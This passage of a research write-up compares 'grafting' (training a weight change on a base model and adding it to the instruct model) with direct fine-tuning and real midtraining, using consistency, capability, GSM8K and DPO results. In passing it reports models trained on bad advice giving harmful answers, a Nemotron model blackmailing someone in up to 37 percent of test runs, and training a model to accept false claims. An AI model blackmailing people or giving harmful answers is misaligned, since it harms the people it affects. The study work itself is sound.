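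For preferences, they had each model choose between pairs drawn from 500 items, then fitted a probability P that it would choose one over the other:

consistency = average of |2P − 1| × 100

A pair that goes the same way 90 percent of the time contributes 80, and one that splits evenly contributes 0. Grafting avoided about a third of the loss for Qwen and almost three quarters for Llama. It made much less difference to the capability score, which combines tests of knowledge, science, instruction following and tool use. Qwen lost 3.1 points with grafting and 5.6 without it, while Llama lost about 6 either way.

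Grafting can also weaken the intended behaviour. A judge model scored responses to 200 prompts designed to elicit that behaviour, and the grafted Llama model scored 32 points below the directly trained one. It improved on the untouched model by only about a third as much as the directly trained model did. A model that has changed less might have fewer side effects, so part of grafting's apparent benefit could come from a weaker intervention.

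A separate experiment reduces this concern. Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to accept five false claims, then compared the grafted model with an earlier checkpoint of the direct run that accepted them about as strongly (82 percent for the graft, 84 for the checkpoint). The grafted model had higher preference consistency (60.1 against 33.1) and capability (78.1 against 66.3), so at least for these claims, the graft caused less damage for about the same effect.

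Teams that have to train an instruct model directly can still make it less likely to confuse made-up things with real ones. Placing a special tag before every training document, without training the model to produce the tag, cut the average probability the model assigned to made-up things being real from 58.8 to 27.7 percent. Doing so also weakened the intended behaviour by about 13 points.

### Compared with real midtraining

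A developer could add the documents during midtraining and then run post-training as usual, but would have to repeat post-training every time the documents changed. Grafting approximates this process with much less compute. To check the approximation, Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the animal-welfare documents mixed with ordinary web text and then ran post-training on 200,000 examples. They trained a control model on only web text before the same post-training.

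| Measure | Control | Real midtraining | Direct | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | 29 | 46 | 66 | 72 |
| Consistency of preferences | 18 | 16 | 11 | 14 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82 | 92 | 3 | 65 |

The graft came closer to the midtrained model than direct training did on the last two measures, and it avoided the collapse in mathematics. On the intended behaviour, it scored 26 points above the midtrained model, a larger gap than with direct training. It also gave made-up names a 50 percent chance of being real, compared with 61 percent after direct training, while real midtraining stayed within five points of the control. The grafted model is therefore a better substitute for the midtrained model overall, but still differs noticeably from it.

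A second comparison shows that a developer who uses a graft to predict what midtraining would achieve in a full training run can be far too optimistic. The comparison used a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model whose developers had added documents about good values during midtraining. After SFT, the control blackmailed someone in 37 percent of test runs and the midtrained model in 31.5 percent, but the grafted model did so in only 1.2 percent. SFT had apparently eroded most of the documents' effect in the midtrained model, but it could not erode the graft, which Nutter and colleagues added afterward.

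They also tested which checkpoint an adapter has to be trained on for grafting to preserve coherence. They trained animal-welfare adapters on OLMo-3-32B before post-training, after SFT, after DPO and on the final instruct model, then added each one to the final model. Preference consistency was 61.3 without an adapter and 63.4 with the one trained before post-training, but it fell to between 31.9 and 44.2 with the others. Starting from a checkpoint with only SFT therefore didn't avoid the damage. The early adapter also worked at every later stage, so a team wouldn't have to retrain it whenever the developer released a new checkpoint from the same base.

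Grafting also worked on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. Preference consistency fell from 67.7 to 56.8 with direct training and to 63.4 with grafting. The intended behaviour was about equally strong with both. Grafting avoided 37 percent of the confusion between real and made-up things, a smaller share than in the main experiments. The test covered only one behaviour and one training run, so it shows that grafting can work at that size, but only roughly how well.

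### What grafting requires

A team needs both the base and tuned checkpoints, which rules out models whose makers withhold the base weights. The layers must also match in size, and extending a model's vocabulary for a new language changes the size of its first and last layers. Huang and colleagues left those layers out when they added the chat vector to Breeze-7B, a Chinese model built on Mistral. The result still scored higher than Breeze's own instruct version, at 7.77 against 7.34.

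The training itself costs about the same as training the instruct model. Evaluation takes more work, because good results on the trained base model don't guarantee good results after grafting. The team has to test the combined model, probably at several strengths:

grafted weights = instruct + α · new change

The graft worked well at α = 1 with documents but not with conversations. Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on conversations containing bad medical advice, which is known to make models give harmful answers to unrelated questions too. Direct training produced such answers 15 percent of the time. The graft produced almost none at α = 1 and needed α = 3 to reach a similar rate. With risky financial advice, the graft reached 12.2 percent at α = 2.5, compared with 17 percent for direct training. They saw the same weakness with other conversation datasets.

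This may also help explain Shadow-FT's good scores on general benchmarks. If a graft trained on conversations has little effect at normal strength, it can easily preserve the instruct model's abilities while adding little to them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because similar grafts noticeably lowered Qwen's mathematics scores in the GIFT experiments.

### Does it work for preference tuning?

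Preference pairs are more like those conversations than like documents, so a graft may need extra strength to teach a preference. Interference also seems more likely, because a team's preferences can conflict with the maker's, while a fact about a fictional company has little to do with instruction tuning.

Some indirect evidence supports adding the change to the tuned model. Llama 2's chat vector includes the effects of preference training, and it carried refusals over to a Chinese model. This shows that weight changes from preference training can work on top of different weights. But Huang and colleagues added the effects of a complete post-training recipe to a model that had no post-training or only SFT, while a team using this method adds its own preferences to a model that already has its maker's preferences.

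Wu and colleagues tested this with DPO on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,000 pairs of mathematics solutions. They either trained the instruct model directly or trained the base model and then grafted the change onto the instruct model. The table shows average scores over 19 benchmarks for two LoRA adapter ranks, where a higher rank means more trainable weights.

| Method | Rank 8 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|
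| Untouched instruct model | 54.77 | 54.77 |
| Direct DPO | 54.80 | 54.62 |
| DPO on the base model, then grafting | 54.96 | 55.39 |

Grafting scored higher at both ranks, but by less than one point. This is encouraging evidence that grafted DPO doesn't damage general abilities. We can't tell much from the scores about whether it teaches preferences well, because the benchmarks measure mathematics, code and knowledge, not whether either model learned to produce the preferred kind of solution more often.

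If a team gives the base model general SFT before running DPO, the total change includes chat training that the instruct model already has. The team could graft only the change from DPO by subtracting the SFT checkpoint, rather than the original base model, from the DPO model. Nutter and colleagues did something similar in their midtraining comparison, where they subtracted the control run so that the graft contained only the effect of the documents. None of these experiments tested this version of grafted DPO.

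The DPO loss also compares the trained model with its own reference, not with the instruct model that will receive the change. The team can measure the missing quantity on preference pairs it kept out of training:

margin = log( π_graft(y_w | x) / π_instruct(y_w | x) ) − log( π_graft(y_l | x) / π_instruct(y_l | x) )

If DPO raised the average margin by 8 on the base model but the graft raises it by only 2 on the instruct model, much of the preference hasn't carried over. The team could then increase α in steps, checking the model's responses and general abilities each time. It should also run DPO directly on the instruct model with the same pairs, since that needs no second checkpoint and, on Llama-3.1-8B, scored within a point of grafting.
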